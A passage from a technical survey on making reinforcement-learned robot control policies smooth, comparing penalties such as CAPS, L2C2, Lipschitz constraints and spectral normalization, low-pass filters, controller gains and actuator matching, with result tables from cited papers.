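It is zero while the command moves at a constant speed, so it leaves large, steady movements free of charge. *Jerk* is the rate of change of acceleration, d³q/dt³ for a joint angle q. Software estimates it from recorded angles, where Δt is the time between recordings:

(q_t − 3q_{t−1} + 3q_{t−2} − q_{t−3}) / Δt³

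Rewards commonly include the first two quantities. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) tests methods on the Unitree G1 humanoid. One of its baselines penalizes only the action rate, and another also penalizes the second-order difference.

In a robot with PD controllers, a penalty on action rate also limits jerk, the rate of change of acceleration. When the target angle jumps, the torque jumps too, and the joint's acceleration jumps in proportion.

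The three quantities differ greatly in how strongly they single out shaking. Take the slow stride and the fast shake from the previous section, and suppose that the commands follow the same two waves. If the control steps are short compared with the shake, the average costs are:

| Penalty | Average cost is proportional to | Cost of the shake, if the stride costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared action rate | A²ω² | 0.4 |
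| Squared second-order difference | A²ω⁴ | 9.8 |
| Squared jerk | A²ω⁶ | 244 |

A penalty on action rate still discourages the shake, because the shake adds to the total penalty. But the stride adds more, so weighting the penalty heavily also slows the walk.

### Penalizing roughness in the reward or in the training loss

A designer can subtract a penalty on jerk or abrupt actions from the reward, as with the penalties on torque and slip. The training algorithm then receives the penalty only as part of the total reward. Because the algorithm explores by adding random noise to the commands, it has to estimate from many noisy samples which adjustments would make the commands smoother.

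Noise added to a policy's actions during training can easily account for most of what an action-rate penalty measures. In *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026) trained a simulated human character with noise of variance 0.01 on each joint's command. Because the noise is independent from one step to the next, it adds an average of 0.02 per joint to the squared action rate. By comparison, a walking policy trained without any smoothing had a squared action rate of only 0.0031 when the noise was switched off.

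The alternative is to put the penalty in the *training loss*, the quantity that the algorithm reduces when it adjusts the network:

L = L_RL + λ L_smooth

L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss, and λ is the weight of the smoothness term. Because the network outputs the commands, the software can differentiate L_smooth and calculate exactly how each network parameter affects it. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) argue for this method in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* because many algorithms rely on a learned estimate of future reward, which can be inaccurate. The method works only for quantities that depend directly on the network. Foot slip and impact force depend on the simulator, which standard training does not differentiate, so penalties on them stay in the reward.

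Reward penalties on action rate remain the most common choice for legged robots, but Christmann, Luo and colleagues (2024) warn in *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies* that the penalty weights are hard to tune. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that earlier studies found these penalties can increase oscillation when task rewards are rare.

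### CAPS

Commands can change quickly for two reasons. Let J be the policy's *Jacobian*, the matrix of how much each command changes with each input. If the sensors report the true state s plus noise ε, the chain rule gives

da/dt = J (ds/dt) + J (dε/dt)

The first term comes from the robot's motion and the second from sensor noise. A policy with a large J turns small sensor errors into large changes in its commands.

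Mysore and colleagues' method, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), has one penalty for each:

L_T = ‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖

L_S = ‖π(s_t) − π(s̄_t)‖

Here π(s) is the command in state s, and s̄_t is s_t with random noise added. The temporal term L_T keeps consecutive commands similar. The spatial term L_S keeps commands similar in similar states, whether or not one follows the other. Mysore and colleagues expected the temporal term to be enough in an accurate simulator and the spatial term to matter for transfer to hardware.

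The first test of CAPS used a one-dimensional problem with no noise or complex physics. The policy receives the distance to a goal and outputs a step, so the ideal command equals the distance. Standard algorithms learned something close to bang-bang control, which overshot and oscillated around the goal. With CAPS, the learned policy was close to the ideal.

To measure smoothness, they split the command signal into its frequencies:

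Sm = (2 / (n f_s)) Σ M_i f_i

M_i is the strength of frequency f_i, n is the number of frequencies, and f_s is the number of commands per second. A higher score means rougher commands, and scores from different tasks are not comparable. CAPS lowered the score for all four algorithms on all four simulated tasks. On a pendulum-balancing task, three of the algorithms lost some reward because the smoother policies took longer to reach the goal.

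The hardware test used a racing-style quadrotor. An earlier controller with carefully tuned rewards had tracked commands decently in simulation, but its oscillations could overheat the real motors, and only a handful of the trained policies could fly. CAPS used a simpler reward and consistently produced policies that could fly, and these policies used almost 80% less power.

### L2C2 and local smoothness

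Penalties of this kind push down the policy's *Lipschitz constant*, the smallest K for which

‖π(x) − π(y)‖ ≤ K ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of states x and y. A low K limits how steeply commands can change anywhere, even where the task requires a sudden switch. The temporal term has a further problem, since a policy that always gives the same command satisfies it perfectly.

*L2C2* (Kobayashi, 2022) proposed a local constraint, which allows a different Lipschitz constant K in each region. For each recorded step from state s to state s′, the method draws an artificial state from a box centred on s, with s′ at one corner. It penalizes differences between the policy's behaviour at s and at the artificial state, more strongly when the two states are closer. The box grows with the robot's speed, so the designer does not have to choose a noise level for every sensor.

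In four noisy simulated tasks, CAPS smoothed so strongly that the policies failed. On the four-legged Ant walker, it reduced the average change between commands from 0.635 to 0.002, but the return fell from 2,724 to 911. With L2C2, the change was 0.531 and the return was 2,763. On a pendulum task that requires switching from swinging up to balancing, CAPS scored 240, compared with 650 without smoothing. Kobayashi used the weights from the public CAPS code without tuning them for these tasks, so the results reflect CAPS's sensitivity to its weights more than its best possible performance.

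### Lipschitz-constrained policies

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, noticed that policies trained with smoothness rewards also had smaller gradients. They decided to penalize the gradient directly, and called the method Lipschitz-constrained policies (LCP). It starts from a constrained problem:

maximize J(π), subject to max over s and a of ‖∇_s log π(a|s)‖² ≤ K²

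In this formula, J(π) is the expected return and π(a|s) is the probability density of command a in state s. The gradient ∇_s measures how quickly the log-probability changes with the state. Three steps turn the formula into an expression a computer can optimize.

1. No one can check every possible state, so the average over recorded states and commands, written E, replaces the maximum.
2. A multiplier λ moves the constraint into the objective, which becomes J(π) − λ (E‖∇_s log π(a|s)‖² − K²). Training maximizes this over policies, while λ rises if the policy breaks the limit and falls if it satisfies it.
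3. The designer fixes λ at a chosen value, λ_gp. The term with K² is then a constant, and dropping it does not affect which policy is best.

The result is

maximize J(π) − λ_gp E‖∇_s log π(a|s)‖²

The first step allows very steep responses in a few states as long as the average is low. The third step replaces the limit with a penalty. The final formula does not contain K, so it does not guarantee any particular smoothness.

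The link to the commands is clearest for the usual policy, which adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to a mean command μ(s). The gradient is then Jᵀ(a − μ)/σ², where J is now the Jacobian of μ. Its squared size, averaged over the noise, is ‖J‖²/σ², where ‖J‖² is the sum of J's squared entries. LCP therefore penalizes the sensitivity of every command to every input.

Chen and colleagues trained humanoids to walk at commanded speeds of up to 0.8 metres a second. They compared Lipschitz-constrained policies (LCP) with smoothness rewards, a low-pass filter on the policy's commands, and no smoothing. They trained each version three times and ran each policy in 1,000 simulated environments for ten seconds. Task return measures only how well the robot follows the commanded speed and turning rate. Jitter is the third derivative of either the policy's commands or the joint angles.

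| Method | Command jitter | Joint jitter | Energy | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 42.19 | 0.41 | 42.68 | 28.87 |
| Low-pass filter | 7.86 | 0.23 | 32.83 | 24.98 |
| Smoothness rewards | 5.74 | 0.19 | 25.92 | 26.56 |
| LCP, weight 0.001 | 3.69 | 0.21 | 27.09 | 26.32 |
| LCP, weight 0.002 | 3.21 | 0.17 | 24.57 | 26.03 |
| LCP, weight 0.005 | 2.10 | 0.15 | 26.24 | 23.92 |
| LCP, weight 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 5.89 | 16.11 |

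At the weight Chen and colleagues chose, 0.002, LCP's return is 0.53 lower than that of smoothness rewards, well within the variation between training runs. Its commands jitter 44% less, but its joints jitter only about 10% less, because the joints' inertia already absorbs much of the roughness. LCP's main advantage here is that it replaces several reward weights with one.

That one weight still matters. At 0.01, the return fell to 16.11 and the average joint velocity dropped by about three quarters, which Chen and colleagues call sluggish. At 0.001, they report that the policy can develop jitter that is dangerous on hardware, even though its average command jitter is lower than that of policies trained with smoothness rewards. A ten-second average evidently misses some of what makes a policy unsafe.

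### Why the roughest policy has the highest return

The policy without smoothing earned the highest return, but Chen and colleagues judged it unsuitable for real robots. These two facts are compatible because every number in the table comes from a simulator, so the returns are simulated (S), not real (R).

A policy that can send any command can also send smooth ones, so the best possible simulated return without smoothing is at least as high as the best with it. Here the unsmoothed policy's return was 2.84 higher than LCP's because it made very fast corrections, which simulated motors carry out perfectly. Real motors could follow only some of those corrections, and the table doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

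Chen and colleagues ran only LCP policies on hardware, where four different humanoids walked without further training of the policies. They judged the unsmoothed policy by its jitter in simulation. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025) tested an unsmoothed policy on hardware in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*.

### Spectral normalization

LCP needs derivatives of derivatives, which take up a lot of graphics memory. Shin and colleagues limit the slope through the network's structure instead. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix W and applies a simple function that, in their network, never stretches differences. The largest factor by which W can stretch any input is its spectral norm, ‖W‖. *Spectral normalization* divides each matrix by this factor:

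Ŵ = W / ‖W‖

No layer can then enlarge a difference between two inputs, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Multiplying the last layer by a coefficient c changes that bound to c. Unlike LCP's penalty, the bound is a hard limit, and it holds even in states not seen in training. The method used 12.1 gigabytes of memory, compared with 19.0 for LCP.

Shin and colleagues tested four versions on the humanoid TOCABI, with a policy that commanded torques 250 times a second. The table shows results from simulation and from a hardware test in which the robot turned on the spot. Tracking error is the squared difference between the commanded and actual velocity, so lower is better.

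| Method | Torque change per step, simulated | Torque change per step, real | Tracking error, simulated | Tracking error, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 27.36 | Failed to walk | 0.0037 | Failed to walk |
| Penalties in the reward | 18.29 | 10.74 | 0.0040 | 0.0120 |
| LCP | 9.80 | 4.48 | 0.0042 | 0.0062 |
| Spectral normalization | 9.25 | 3.46 | 0.0039 | 0.0154 |

The unsmoothed policy tracked best in simulation but was the only one that could not walk on the real robot, where it vibrated and failed in all three tests. This is direct evidence for the reversal between simulation and hardware that Chen and colleagues assumed, though it comes from one robot and five-second trials.

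The failed policy's simulated joint acceleration was only 8% higher than the spectrally normalized policy's, while its torque changes were three times as large. Shin and colleagues conclude that simulated measurements cannot always predict vibration and that the final check has to be on hardware.

Spectral normalization gave the smoothest torques in this test but the largest tracking error in all three tests. Its coefficient is also hard to set. The reported policies used 0.2, while 1.0 left visible jitter and 0.1 prevented the policy from learning to walk.

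### Comparisons across tasks

The benchmark by Christmann and colleagues covers seven loss-based and network-based methods on eight simulated tasks, with nine training runs each. No method was best on every task. Spectral normalization of only the last layer reduced the return from 5,025 to 166 on a task in which a robot hand turns a cube. CAPS worked well on most tasks but reduced the return on a lunar-landing task from 170 to −117. The most reliable method combined L2C2 with LipsNet, a network that rescales its output according to its own slope. Excluding two tasks with very variable results, this combination made commands 26.8% smoother on average and lost at most 2.8% of the return.

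Three of the tasks also ran on a real four-legged robot, where the differences were smaller. Domain randomization alone made the commands much smoother, probably because a policy trained with noisy sensors gains little from reacting to every small change. Every method improved on this baseline in velocity tracking, but several were rougher than it when imitating an animal's gait and standing on the hind legs. A smoothing method that looks effective in a clean simulator may therefore add little to a policy already trained with randomization.

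In the same experiments, when someone lifted the robot or flipped it over, ordinary policies tended to send bursts of rapid commands that could damage the motors. With LipsNet and L2C2, the robot stopped moving until it was upright on the ground again.

### What the 2026 papers changed

CAPS and L2C2 compare real states with artificial ones, which the robot might never reach. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) uses only recorded states. Its method, ASAP, treats two states as similar if both could have followed the same previous state. A second output of the network predicts the policy's next command from the previous state. The loss pulls the actual command towards this prediction, which approximates the average command over all the states that might have followed.

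ASAP adds a second-order penalty from *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024):

‖(a_{t+1} − 2a_t + a_{t−1}) / (tanh(a_{t+1} − a_{t−1}) + ε)‖²

Here ε is a small constant. The denominator is larger when the command moves steadily in one direction, so a small deviation is penalized less within a large movement. A command that flips back and forth at every step returns to its old value after two steps, which makes the denominator almost zero and the penalty very large.

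When a simulated robot arm had to reach for a target, ASAP reduced the roughness score by 31% and the average position error from 0.90 to 0.62 centimetres. When the arm had to lift a cube, the average return hardly changed, but its variation doubled. Kwak and Hwang attribute the wider variation to reduced exploration, which left some training runs without a good solution.

Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, found that the original L2C2 had hardly smoothed policies at all. They identify three faults:

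- L2C2 measures the distance to an artificial state by whichever input changed most. With 45 inputs, the largest of 45 random changes averages 98% of the maximum, so almost every artificial state counts as distant and receives the weakest penalty.
- Its measure of the difference between two policies has an upper limit. Where the policy is roughest, the measure levels off and no longer indicates which way to improve.
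- It averages over all states, so it keeps smoothing states that are already smooth instead of concentrating on the worst ones.

The new version corrects all three. The researchers think that earlier good results with L2C2, including those in the 2024 benchmark, came indirectly from smoothing the learned estimate of future reward. On a real Unitree Go2, a policy trained with the new version moved its joints less and used less energy than the ordinary policy, while following commands about as accurately. When the commands changed direction abruptly, the ordinary policy fell and the smoothed one stayed upright. Both policies were trained with the usual smoothness terms in the reward, so the loss term provided a benefit that those terms had not.

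Ahn and colleagues contradict a more basic assumption. CAPS and most of its successors include a spatial penalty because a temporal one seems to offer no protection against sensor noise. Ahn and colleagues prove that it offers some. Suppose two states u and v can both lead to the same next state s′. The temporal penalty pulls the commands in u and v towards the command in s′, and so towards each other. On average,

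E‖μ(u) − μ(v)‖² ≤ 2 E‖μ(s) − μ(s′)‖²

where the right-hand side is twice the temporal penalty. The inequality holds because the average squared distance between two random members of a group is twice the group's variance, and the variance is never more than the average squared distance to any fixed point. It covers only states that share a possible next state. The authors assume that neighbouring states usually do, and support this with experiments.

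CATS uses the temporal penalty alone and gradually raises its weight during training. Across five simulated tasks and two algorithms, it had the lowest roughness score in nine of the ten combinations and a higher return than the unsmoothed policy in all ten. On Ant, with one of the algorithms, it cut the roughness score from 1.46 to 0.13, while CAPS cut it only to 1.22. The higher returns suggest that smoothing sometimes helps training find a better policy. This is compatible with the theoretical argument that restrictions cannot raise the best simulated return, because that argument applies to the best possible policy, and training often stops short of it.

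Two of the 2026 papers also report that LCP fails to smooth policies, but both comparisons have weaknesses. Kobayashi and Yamanaka chose LCP's weight so that training would work on one task, a double pendulum, and kept it for the others. Xie and colleagues gave LCP the same weight as their own penalty on ‖J‖². Their version of LCP's formula omits the division by σ², so its average is σ²‖J‖². With their noise variance of 0.01, LCP's penalty was about 100 times weaker than theirs, and its results were close to those with no smoothing, as expected for so weak a penalty. LCP did smooth TOCABI's walk in tests by Shin and colleagues, and *DAMP* (2026), a humanoid system, still uses it.

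### Backflips and other fast motions

Xie and colleagues penalize ‖J‖² itself, which they call the *action Jacobian penalty*. LCP estimates this quantity from random commands, while the new penalty calculates it exactly. In an ordinary network the calculation makes each training step about 1.5 times as slow. They therefore designed a network that outputs a matrix K_t and a vector k_t from the reference motion alone, and computes the command as

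a_t = K_t s_t + k_t + â_t

where â_t contains the joint angles of the reference motion. The Jacobian is then simply K_t, so the penalty costs almost nothing to compute.

Researchers trained a simulated human character to imitate recorded motions. The table gives the percentage of the command signal's energy above 10 hertz, which is roughly the limit of human motor control.

| Method | Walking | Backflip | Table tennis footwork |
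|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 8.8 | 26.6 | 27.1 |
| Action-rate penalty in the reward, weight 0.01 | 9.2 | 11.8 | 13.6 |
| Action-rate penalty in the reward, weight 0.1 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Action-rate penalty in the reward, weight 1 | 1.5 | Failed to learn | 0.5 |
| Jacobian penalty, ordinary network | 2.1 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Jacobian penalty, linear network | 0.9 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

The heaviest action-rate penalty gave the smoothest footwork and very smooth walking, but with it the character could not learn a backflip. Without smoothing, the squared action rate of the backflip was almost 50 times that of walking, so the same weight penalizes a backflip far more. Speed alone does not explain the failure, because the footwork drill also involves rapid sideways hops and the character still learned it under the heaviest penalty. The penalty probably affects a backflip more because the motion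 depends on a short, violent push-off, and an attempt with a weaker push receives little reward.

The Jacobian penalty had the same weight for all motions, and the policy could still perform the backflip. In the equation for da/dt, a small J limits how strongly the policy responds to each change of state, but during a backflip the state changes very fast, so the commands can still change quickly. The penalty therefore does not guarantee smooth commands, and Xie and colleagues suggest that this is why it worked less well on the backflip than on the other motions.

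Smoothing has a similar drawback in other tasks. Kobayashi and Yamanaka's stronger smoothing reduced the return on Ant, where the aim is to run as fast as possible. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) advises designers of highly dynamic behaviours to weigh smoothness against responsiveness. Chen and colleagues tested LCP only on walking, and they name running and jumping as the next steps.

There is still little hardware evidence for fast motions. Xie and colleagues tested their backflip only in simulation. Their method produced a hop combined with a table tennis stroke on a real Boston Dynamics Spot with an arm, but they had also given the simulator a realistic model of the leg motors, so the result does not show how much the penalty contributed to the successful transfer.

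## Filters and limits on motor commands

A penalty discourages large or abrupt commands, but the policy can still send them. Designers can also filter or limit the network's commands so that some never reach the motor.

### From network output to motor torque

Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026), in *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, write out this path for the Unitree G1 humanoid. Software multiplies each output by a scale and adds it to a reference pose. A PD controller turns the resulting target angle into a torque, and the software caps the torque at the motor's limit. Other systems also clip the output or smooth it with a *low-pass filter*, a rule that lets slow changes through and weakens fast ones. With all five stages, the path looks like this:

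| Stage | What it does | What it makes impossible | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip | Limits each output to a range, such as −1 to +1 | Outputs outside the range | Jumps from one end to the other at every step |
| Scale | Converts the output to an angle | With a clip, targets far from the reference pose | The same jumps, in radians |
| Low-pass filter | Mixes each new target with earlier ones | With a clip, large sudden jumps in the target | Fast, small movements |
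| PD controller | Pulls the joint towards the target | Setting the joint's angle directly | Spikes in torque |
| Torque limit | Caps the torque | Torque above the cap | Switching between full torque in each direction |

The clip and the torque limit restrict the size of a command but not how often it changes. Bang-bang control fits entirely within both.

A low-pass filter can't rule out fast shaking on its own. If it cuts a fast shake to a fifth of its size, the policy can compensate by commanding a shake five times as large. Clipping the commands before filtering them means the policy can compensate only until its commands fill the allowed range.

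### How a low-pass filter works

A first-order filter turns a command x into a smoother command y that always moves towards x:

T ẏ + y = x

The time constant T sets how slowly y follows. On a robot, the software usually computes

y_t = β y_{t−1} + (1 − β) x_t

where β is close to 1 − h/T if the control step h is short. *Heavy Metal Acrobatics* (2026) uses this form for a skid-steer loader that tips up and balances. Its policy could run on the machine without a filter but behaved better with one.

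If the command is a wave of frequency f, the filter's output is a smaller wave that arrives later:

gain = f_c / √(f² + f_c²)

lag = arctan(f / f_c)

The gain is the size of the output wave relative to the input wave, and the lag is the delay expressed as an angle, where a full cycle is 360 degrees. The *cutoff frequency* f_c equals 1/(2πT). With a cutoff of 4 hertz, a 2-hertz stride keeps 89% of its size and lags by 27 degrees, or 37 milliseconds. A 20-hertz shake keeps 20% of its size and lags by 79 degrees.

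### Why fast shaking can still pay

A small movement can still be a fast one. If the command swings by A radians either way, its highest velocity after the filter is 2πf times its remaining size:

2πf · A · f_c / √(f² + f_c²)

At high frequencies the square root is almost equal to f, so the two cancel and the velocity levels off at 2πf_c·A. Doubling the frequency in this range roughly halves the size of the filtered shake, but it also halves the time each cycle takes.

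A second-order filter removes this loophole. The common *Butterworth* design, which keeps the gain as flat as possible below the cutoff, has a second-order gain of

f_c² / √(f⁴ + f_c⁴)

The shake's amplitude is now inversely proportional to the square of its frequency, so its velocity also falls as the frequency rises. The table compares the two filters for a cutoff of 4 hertz and a command that swings 0.1 radians either way. Velocities are in radians per second.

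| Frequency | First-order gain | First-order lag | First-order velocity | Second-order gain | Second-order lag | Second-order velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Hz | 0.89 | 27° | 1.12 | 0.97 | 43° | 1.22 |
| 4 Hz | 0.71 | 45° | 1.78 | 0.71 | 90° | 1.78 |
| 10 Hz | 0.37 | 68° | 2.33 | 0.16 | 146° | 0.99 |
| 20 Hz | 0.20 | 79° | 2.46 | 0.04 | 164° | 0.50 |
| 50 Hz | 0.08 | 85° | 2.51 | 0.006 | 174° | 0.20 |

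Suppose a crude model of water makes the thrust from a fin proportional to its speed squared. With the first-order filter, shaking the fin at 20 hertz would produce nearly five times the thrust of a 2-hertz stroke, even though the fin would move only 0.02 radians either way. With the second-order filter, the shaking would produce about a sixth of the thrust of the 2-hertz stroke. A policy can therefore still exploit a simulator that wrongly rewards velocity if its commands pass through only a first-order filter.

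The second-order filter leaves a similar loophole for acceleration. Acceleration grows with the square of frequency, so after filtering it levels off instead of falling. If the simulator's error grows with acceleration, the designer needs a third-order filter, which adds even more lag.

These figures describe the target angle. The joint itself may move less, depending on the gains of its PD controller.

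### A filter on a bipedal robot

Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control*, trained the human-sized robot Cassie to walk, run and jump. Its policy sends target angles 33 times a second. A Butterworth filter with a 4-hertz cutoff smooths them, and PD controllers then compute the torques 2,000 times a second. Their description of the filter doesn't give its order, so it's unclear whether the velocity loophole remains. A first-order Butterworth filter is the same as an ordinary first-order filter.

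Li and colleagues tested the filter by training Cassie in simulation to jump on the spot with and without it, keeping all other settings the same. The robot learned to jump either way, but without the filter its motion was jittery and training ended with a much lower return. They explain that it is harder for the policy to suppress fast jitter without the filter.

A designer who removes the filter has to put more weight on smoothness in the reward. According to Li and colleagues, too much weight can easily lead the robot to stand still and never try to jump. A filter doesn't reward inactivity. The paper reports no measurements for the heavier weighting, so this claim rests more on practical experience than on experimental results.

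Li and colleagues kept the smoothness rewards alongside the filter. The filter acts only on the policy's output, and the robot can still oscillate when its joints move fast.

A filter's output also depends on earlier commands, so a policy that receives only the current sensor readings can't predict it. Cassie's policy receives two seconds of its own past commands and sensor readings, which lets it account for the filter.

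### A filter that protected a cart-pole

In a cart-pole, a motor drives a cart along a track to swing a hanging pendulum upright and balance it. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, trained one policy for the swing-up and another for balancing. The balancing policy worked in the laboratory without a filter. The swing-up policy succeeded in simulation, but on the real track it switched the motor between nearly full voltage in each direction. The cart slipped and its plastic wheels broke within about two seconds.

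In one recorded burst, the voltage went from −6.5 to 9.1 volts in 0.02 seconds, a rate of about 780 volts a second. The reward included a penalty on the squared command. If the command is in volts, that penalty was at most 1 per step, compared with 10 for a hanging pendulum, so it had little influence. Adding noise to the simulation reproduced the large, rapid voltage swings.

Xu and Tran then added a first-order filter with a time constant of 0.3 seconds to both the simulator and the real controller. Because the voltage is limited to between -10 and 10 volts, the filtered voltage can't change faster than 20/0.3, or about 67 volts per second. They also varied some of the motor's parameters during training.

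Only one of the new swing-up policies worked on the real cart. It typically took 15 to 40 seconds to bring the pendulum upright and hand over to the balancing policy, and it could swing the pendulum up again after someone knocked it down. Another policy kept the pendulum swinging for 200 seconds without getting it upright. The filter made failures much less destructive, but it didn't ensure that a policy would work.

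This filter is very strong. Its cutoff is about 0.53 hertz, below the pendulum's natural frequency for small swings, which is about 0.75 hertz based on its listed mass and length. At 0.75 hertz, the filter reduces the command's amplitude by about 40% and delays it by 55 degrees. Xu and Tran chose a high time constant to protect the equipment and say that tuning it could improve performance.

### Setting bounds on commands

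In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) based the clipping range for motor commands on the joint limits of the G1 and Booster T1 robots. Each joint's bound is the distance from its default angle to its limit, which reduced the need to tune the range by hand.

Keeping position targets within a joint's limits also restricts torque, because a PD controller's torque depends on the distance to the target. If a joint has a stiffness of 100 newton-metres per radian and is 0.1 radians from its limit, a target at the limit produces at most 10 newton-metres in that direction. Seo and colleagues later found that training was also stable without these bounds, and recommend removing them if the robot can't produce enough torque.

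Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondMimic*, deliberately don't clip targets at the joint limits. Their humanoid performs cartwheels and jumping spins with fairly soft joints, and they treat the target as a way to request torque, not as an angle the joint should reach. They set the scale for each joint to

α = 0.25 τ_max / k_p

where τ_max is the motor's maximum torque. At the default pose, an output of 1 then requests a quarter of the maximum torque, and full torque takes an output of 4. Clipping outputs to between −1 and +1 would take away most of the motor's strength in that pose. Without the clip, the torque limit is the only hard cap on the command, and penalties on joint limits and action rate have to do the rest.

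Some designers leave the torque limit out of training. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on robot arms, reports that capping torque in the simulator made learning worse because it distorted the link between commands and motion, so the limit applied only on the real robot. This is risky because a policy may learn to depend on torque that the real robot cannot supply under its limit, as the front-flip experiments by Kang and colleagues showed. The arm's policy updated its target only ten times a second and its controller was tuned for smooth motion, which probably kept most torques below the limit.

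### Controller gains and control rate

A joint with a PD controller is itself a second-order low-pass filter. If the joint has inertia I, designers can choose the gains from a natural frequency ω₀ and a damping ratio ζ:

k_p = I ω₀²  and  k_d = 2ζ I ω₀

The joint follows targets that change more slowly than its natural frequency, ω₀, and responds less and less to faster ones. With a damping ratio below 1, it can overshoot the target, and with a ratio above 1, it approaches the target slowly. At 0.707, it responds exactly like a second-order Butterworth filter. *Push the Limit* (2026) uses natural frequencies of 2 to 5 hertz and damping ratios of 0.5 to 0.707 for the legs and waist of a sprinting humanoid. Even without a separate filter, these joints greatly reduce a 20-hertz oscillation in their targets.

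Stiff gains remove this protection because the joint follows fast targets closely. Liao and colleagues add that high gains amplify sensor noise and make joints less able to absorb impacts. In *ECO* (2026), a humanoid became unstable whenever its feet touched the ground until its designers lowered the ankle gains.

In *Tune to Learn*, Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) tested how controller gains affect transfer to a real Franka robot arm that had to reach a target. They measured the real arm separately for each pair of gains, adjusted the simulator to match, and trained new policies. Simulated and real motion differed most under stiff gains with heavy damping. The usual failure was high-frequency oscillation, which randomizing the simulator didn't remove. The same controllers were stable when the commands were smooth, so the oscillation arose from the policy and the controller reacting to each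 other.

The simulator had matched the real arm best at those same gains, with less than a tenth of the error found at other gains. Bronars and colleagues suggest that stiff controllers hide small errors during measurement but respond to them with large torques once a policy is in control. As with Singh's learned simulators, matching recorded motion more closely didn't make transfer safer.

The control rate also limits how fast a policy's commands can oscillate. At ten commands a second, they can complete at most five cycles a second. Across all the gains that Bronars and colleagues tested, the share of runs that failed because of jitter fell from 21.8% at 100 commands a second to 5.0% at ten.

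A policy with soft gains can still act forcefully. Bronars and colleagues trained one to hold its pose stiffly against pushes, which it can do by sending targets far beyond the intended angle. The choice of gains made little difference to accuracy in simulated tests by Amadio and Mingo Hoffman, where stiffer gains reduced the G1's joint-angle error by 3% and raised its body-orientation error by 8%.

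### Making the real motor match the simulated one

Filters and soft gains help little if the motor responds wrongly even to slow commands. *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026) reports that the motors on the Mini Pupper 2, a low-cost four-legged robot, moved very differently from the PD model used in training. The policy was therefore run without feedback from the joints, and its commands were filtered at 8 hertz and scaled down to between 60% and 75%.

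The usual remedy is a better model of the motor. Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, instead change the real motor's controller so that the motor behaves like the simulated one. Let r be the policy's target, F the response of the simulated joint and y the angle of the real joint. The controller sends the motor

u = (F / P̂) r + K (F r − y)

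where P̂ is a simple model of the motor. The first part is the input that would produce the simulated motion if the model were exact. The second part corrects any remaining difference, with a strength set by K. If P is the real motor, ΔP the relative error of the model and d a disturbance such as friction, the joint's motion is

y = (1 + ΔP / (1 + PK)) F r + (P / (1 + PK)) d

When PK is large, both errors shrink and the joint follows F r, the simulated motion. If PK is 9, a 30% error in the motor model leaves only a 3% error in the response. An optional *disturbance observer* estimates and cancels friction and other unexpected torques.

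The researchers tested the method on a geared motor that followed a slow wave and on a seven-joint arm that traced a figure of eight. The table gives the average distance from the simulated motion.

| Controller | Single joint (radians) | Arm's tip (millimetres) |
|---|---|---|
| Factory controller | 0.049 | 37 |
| Hand-tuned PD controller | 0.033 | 4.7 |
| New controller | 0.0026 | 2.6 |
| New controller with disturbance observer | 0.0018 | 1.3 |

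A humanoid with the same type of controller also walked without further training. Its designers used the *BeyondMimic* training software and replaced only the motor model and controller.

The single-joint test used a wave with a period of 2.5 seconds, so it shows little about how accurately the motor would follow a fast shake. But the simulated joints responded slowly, so a policy trained with them has little to gain from shaking them. The humanoid's joints had a natural frequency of about 5 hertz, and at 20 hertz such a joint moves only 6% as far as its target does.

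The method can't exceed the motor's limits on torque and response speed. It also treats each joint's inertia as constant. That is reasonable for the highly geared motors in these robots, because the motor's own inertia dominates, but not for the lightly geared motors on many agile legged robots.

### Delay, exploration and agility

Every filter delays commands. A first-order filter with a 4-hertz cutoff delays slow movements by about 40 milliseconds, and a second-order Butterworth filter with the same cutoff delays them by about 56. The Minitaur's entire delay between sensors and policy was typically 15 to 19 milliseconds. Designers know a filter's delay exactly, unlike delays in the hardware, so they can include it in training.

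In *Sim2Dust*, Orsula, Geist and colleagues (2025) measured how filtering affected tracking accuracy on a small rover that followed a moving target across gravel. Its policy sent 25 speed commands a second. They compared the unfiltered policy with three filtered versions: an average of five commands, a Savitzky–Golay filter, which fits a smooth curve to the last nine commands, and a fourth-order Butterworth filter with a cutoff of 2.5 hertz. The table gives the average distance from the target at three speeds.

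| Filter | 5 cm/s | 15 cm/s | 25 cm/s | Jerk, relative to no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 cm | 3.3 cm | 3.6 cm | 100% |
| Average of five commands | 2.2 cm | 3.7 cm | 4.2 cm | 33% |
| Savitzky–Golay | 2.6 cm | 5.0 cm | 64.9 cm | 30% |
| Butterworth | 2.8 cm | 4.3 cm | 4.9 cm | 39% |

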